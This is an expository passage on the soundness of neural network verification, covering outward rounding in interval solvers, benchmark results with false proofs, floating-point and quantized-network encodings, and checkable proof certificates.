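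*Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification* (Tsao and Talbot, 2026) compared Gurobi with IBEX, an interval solver, on six equations containing sines and cosines. IBEX returns boxes, made up of one interval per unknown, that are guaranteed to contain a true solution. For three of the six unknowns, Gurobi's value lay outside IBEX's interval, by at most about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴. So Gurobi's solutions are not exact, but an error that small would rarely change a verdict. The equations also did not come from a neural network.

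### Boxes that may contain no solution

An interval solver returns a candidate solution when a box it has not ruled out becomes narrower than a preset limit. The box may still contain no solution, because the interval bounds on it can be slightly too wide.

Candidates are easier to test for networks than for most systems of equations, because the inputs determine every other variable. The solver can take one input from the box, usually the midpoint, and test it on the real network like any other counterexample. If that input doesn't violate the property, another point in the box still might, so the solver has to lower the limit and keep splitting the box.

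More splitting does not always help. For example, it cannot prove that the output of the running example with sigmoids never exceeds its exact maximum, tanh(¼), or about 0.24492. Raising the bound to 0.245 leaves a margin of 0.00008, which is enough for the search to finish. This weaker claim is also more useful in practice, because rounding could push the deployed program's output slightly above tanh(¼).

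### Rounding outward

Interval solvers can avoid losing solutions by rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up at every step, as iSAT's sigmoid propagator does. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, this gives the interval [2²⁴, 2²⁴ + 2] for 2²⁴ + 1. Subtracting 2²⁴ leaves [0, 2], which contains the correct answer, 1.

The intervals usually become only slightly wider, except where large terms cancel, as they do here. Running time can increase much more, because processors have to switch rounding modes repeatedly. PyTorch, which many verifiers use to run on graphics processors, offers no control over rounding, so the verifier PyRAT guarantees outward rounding only on ordinary processors. In Tsao and Talbot's experiments, the version for ordinary processors answered one of nine queries within five minutes. The version for graphics processors, without outward rounding, answered three and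 got two of them wrong. The hardware differed too, so the comparison does not show how much outward rounding alone slows verification.

### JET and the nine instances

Tsao and Talbot built JET, an interval solver that rounds outward on graphics processors. It encodes each ReLU as a native max constraint, without a binary variable. It breaks every constraint into pieces with at most three variables, such as x = y + z, which suit the hardware. A neuron with 100 inputs becomes about 200 such pieces, half products and half additions. JET propagates bounds forward and backward, splits only the input ranges, and runs the network on the midpoint of each box.

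The test used nine of the 100 instances in SAT-ReLU, a benchmark from the 2025 competition whose correct answers are known. Tsao and Talbot switched off adversarial attacks so that the tools had to rely on their solvers, and allowed five minutes per instance.

| Tool | Right | Wrong | Not settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralSAT (either processor) | 8 | 0 | 1 |
| Marabou | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| JET (either processor) | 2 | 0 | 7 |
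| PyRAT, ordinary processor | 1 | 0 | 8 |
| PyRAT, graphics processor | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| α,β-CROWN, ordinary processor | 0 | 2 | 7 |
| α,β-CROWN, graphics processor | 0 | 1 | 8 |

All the wrong verdicts were false proofs on the same two small instances. α,β-CROWN had made no mistakes on this benchmark in the competition, where it used attacks and a MILP solver.

Rounding is a plausible cause of the false proofs. The benchmark turns logical formulas into ReLU networks, much as the NP-hardness proof for ReLU verification does. In the version that *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* describes, a violation occurs only where the outputs reach their thresholds exactly, so a rounding error in the last digit can hide the violation. But Tsao and Talbot did not trace the false proofs to rounding, and a programming mistake could also have caused them.

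JET's lack of wrong verdicts is weak evidence that it is reliable. It gave only two verdicts, both counterexamples that it had confirmed by running the network, and it never produced a proof that could have been wrong. Even a tool that got half its verdicts wrong would get two out of two right a quarter of the time. JET also failed to settle any of the six medium and large instances, which Tsao and Talbot attribute to the large number of three-variable constraints or to intervals that were too loose.

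### Planting counterexamples

A false proof is hard to catch when nobody knows the right answer. In the 2023 competition, Marabou reported proofs for every query in a vision-transformer benchmark, and no other tool found a counterexample to any of them. The proofs later turned out to be unsound because of a problem with an external solver.

In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) got around this by training networks to misclassify particular inputs and resist attacks everywhere else. The benchmark has 26 small networks with ReLU, sigmoid or tanh activations. It keeps only the 206 planted counterexamples that strong attacks, with up to 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each, failed to find. Because each of these cases has a known counterexample, any proof that the network is robust there must be wrong.

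The verifiers had 100 seconds per query. The table shows how many false proofs each one produced on the three kinds of network where any occurred:

| Verifier | Average pooling (20 cases) | Tanh (18) | Vision transformer (20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, splitting neurons | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| α,β-CROWN, splitting inputs | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT, splitting neurons | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT, splitting inputs | 4 | 0 | 0 |
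| Marabou, 2023 version | 0 | 10 | 19 |
| Marabou, 2024 version | 0 | 0 | not supported |
| PyRAT | 0 | 0 | not supported |

A tool can get a zero without finding any counterexamples. PyRAT found none of the 206, so it left every case it could handle undecided.

α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT failed for the same reason. Both used a library that assumed the windows of an average-pooling layer never overlap, and it computed wrong bounds without warning when they did. Its developers have since fixed this. Marabou's developers suspect the connection to Gurobi, but the exact cause is unknown. Zhou and colleagues did not trace any of the false proofs to rounding, so outward rounding alone would not make a verifier trustworthy.

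The annual competition now includes a version of the benchmark. Kaulen and colleagues report that every instance in 2025 had a counterexample, so any "unsatisfiable" answer pointed to a bug. The 2026 version added a residual network, in which some connections skip layers.

### Proofs about a different program

Outward rounding keeps a proof about the real-number network sound, but the proof may not hold for the deployed program. If a verifier adds 2²⁴, −2²⁴ and 1 in that order, every step is exact and it obtains the interval [1, 1]. A program using 32-bit floating point that adds the 1 before subtracting 2²⁴ outputs 0, which lies outside the interval.

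Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, distinguish between theoretical soundness, which concerns the real-number network, and practical soundness, which concerns every output the deployed program could produce. They modified a digit classifier so that its behavior depended on the precision or order of its arithmetic. The classifier was right 98.11% of the time in some environments and 0.11% in others. One version switched between these accuracies on the same graphics processor and library when it processed ten images at a time instead of one.

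They then ran ten verifier set-ups on four of these networks, with 100 images each. A practically sound verifier would have certified none of the images. All ten set-ups passed this test on the easiest network, four passed on a harder one, and none passed on the other two. In one of those two, the bad behavior depended on precision. In the other, it depended on an order of addition that did not occur in any of the eight environments tested, so it was possible in principle but never observed.

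These networks were built to deceive verifiers, so the results do not show how often rounding changes the verdict for an ordinary network. The results matter most to someone checking a network from an untrusted supplier. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) had already used floating-point errors to show that two verifiers were unsound.

If the deployed program always uses the same precision and order of operations, a verifier can follow the same steps with outward rounding, and its bounds will hold. When the order can vary, a safe margin may be enough, though Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the order with the largest or smallest result is NP-hard. By a standard result in numerical analysis, rounding in 32-bit arithmetic changes a weighted sum of n terms by at most about n · 2⁻²⁴ times the sum of the terms' absolute values, whatever the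 order. For 784 terms whose absolute values add up to 10, the margin is less than 0.0005. Widening every pre-activation interval by such a margin takes little computation. Activation functions need separate margins, as do fast convolution methods that replace the sum with a different calculation.

### Bit-vectors for quantized networks

The constraints can also encode the device's own arithmetic. This is most natural for quantized networks, which store numbers in a few bits to save memory and energy. SMT solvers can represent these numbers as bit-vectors, which are fixed-length strings of bits with the same addition and multiplication as on a chip. *Neural Model Checking* (2024) multiplies each weight and bias by 2ᶠ, where f sets the precision, and drops the fractional part.

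*Verifying Quantized Neural Networks using SMT-Based Model Checking* (Sena, Song and colleagues, 2021) gives an example showing that quantization can change whether a network satisfies a property. The network computes ReLU(2x₁ − 3x₂) + ReLU(x₁ + 4x₂), and its output must be at least 2.7. For x₁ = 0.749 and x₂ = 0.498, the real-number network outputs 2.745, which meets the requirement. With six bits after the binary point, the inputs become 47/64 and 31/64, and the quantized network violates the requirement with an output of about 2.69.

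Bit-vectors are hard for a solver because it has to handle the individual bits of every multiplication. Rewriting the arithmetic can help. Bitwuzla, the solver used in *Neural Model Checking*, slowed down significantly on negative numbers, so the encoding adds up the positive and negative weights separately. It also replaces multiplications with shifts and additions. For example, 5x becomes 4x + x, where 4x is x shifted two bits to the left. *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* (2020) uses interval bounds to remove branches of the activation function that can never occur, just as MILP encodings drop stable ReLUs.

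Running times vary widely. *Incremental Verification of Fixed-Point Implementations of Neural Networks* took a median of about 46 hours per run to check sigmoid networks written for graphics processors, and found violations in roughly 86% of 21 test cases. A year later, Sena and colleagues added interval bounds and simplified the code before passing it to the solver, and verified networks with hundreds of neurons in less than an hour. The two papers used different test cases, so comparing their running times does not directly measure the speedup.

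### Lookup tables

Sena and colleagues also replace sigmoid and tanh with lookup tables, which list an output for each of a limited number of inputs. Small devices often use such tables too, because computing an exponential takes too long. If the deployed code uses the same table as the constraints, the encoding is exact and the constraints contain no exponential. GELU or SiLU would then be no harder to encode than sigmoid.

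The effort depends on the size of the table. A neuron with an 8-bit pre-activation needs at most 256 entries, but one with a 16-bit pre-activation could need 65,536, and the solver may have to treat many of these entries as separate cases for every neuron.

If the device computes the sigmoid in some other way, the constraints need an error term, as with any other substitute. Looking up the nearest entry in a table with entries 0.01 apart gives an error of up to 0.00125 where the sigmoid is steepest, plus any rounding error in the entries.

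### Floating-point constraints

Floating-point numbers are harder still, because every addition has to align its operands, add them and round the result. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* tested eight general-purpose program verifiers on 912 pieces of neural-network code, ranging from single activation functions to whole networks. The verifiers had 900 seconds of processor time for each piece. On average, they gave the right verdict on 11% and a wrong one on 3%.

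CBMC settled the most cases correctly, 371, but got another 121 wrong. ESBMC got 162 right, mostly on single functions or layers, and none wrong. On networks built from logical formulas, it solved 16 of 96 cases, and all 16 had formulas of at most eight variables. Among later versions of ESBMC, the 2025 version solved 231 of the 912 cases but made ten mistakes, and the 2026 version solved only 114 but made none.

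For smooth activations, the verifier also needs the code of the math library that the device will use, because the C standard does not specify exactly how to round an exponential. When given one library's code, CBMC returned 57 verdicts instead of 169 on the 180 cases that called library functions, but almost all the verdicts it no longer returned had been wrong. ESBMC settled 54 cases instead of 66 because it had more code to analyze.

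### Proofs that another program can check

Verifiers are large programs, and proving them correct is rarely feasible. As *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) explains, a verifier can instead output a proof certificate that a much simpler program checks, so only the checker has to be trustworthy.

Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, added certificates to Marabou. Each certificate is a tree that records how the search split the ReLUs into cases. At the end of each branch, it gives multipliers that combine the linear equations into a contradiction. Take the ReLU version of the running example, in the case where both of the first two neurons are active, and suppose that a violation requires z₃ ≥ 1.2. The equations are

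- z₃ − a₁ + a₂ = 0
- a₁ − 2x = 0
- a₂ − 2x + 1 = 0

Multiplying them by 1, 1 and −1 and adding the results gives z₃ − 1 = 0, so z₃ cannot be 1.2 or more. The checker only has to repeat this sum, without searching for the multipliers.

Writing the certificates increased Marabou's running time by an average of 5.7% on 113 properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks that it reported as proved. Marabou ran without some of its usual techniques for tightening bounds, because the certificates did not support them yet. The checker rejected 77 of more than 1.46 million branch endings. The SMT solver cvc5 then checked each of these in under 20 seconds and confirmed Marabou's verdicts.

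These certificates cover ReLU and can be extended to other piecewise-linear functions, but not to sigmoid or tanh. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* also covers ReLU, and uses exact fractions so that the checker never rounds. In one example, the output is ReLU(x₁ − ¾) + ReLU(x₂ − ¾), with both inputs between 0 and 1. The upper side of the triangle relaxation bounds the two terms by x₁/4 and x₂/4, which proves that the output is at most ½. Since the output can equal ½, the proof has no room for rounding errors. The certificate is still about the network in real-number arithmetic, so the deployed program needs a margin for its own rounding.

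*Certified but Private* (2026) shows how to check a bounding line for sigmoid, tanh or arctan at only four points: the two ends of the input range and the two points where the curve has the same slope as the line. The paper uses this check in zero-knowledge proofs, which can convince someone that a network passed verification without revealing its weights.

Such a check can catch a bound that rounding has made invalid. For the first sigmoid neuron, the smallest-area upper line on the range from −2 to 2 is 0.2041z₁ + 0.5273, with coefficients rounded to four decimals. This line lies above the sigmoid at z₁ = 2 and at z₁ = ±0.917, where the curve and the line have the same slope. At z₁ = −2, however, the line gives 0.1191 and the sigmoid is 0.1192, so the line is not an upper bound. Raising the constant to 0.5275 makes the bound valid.
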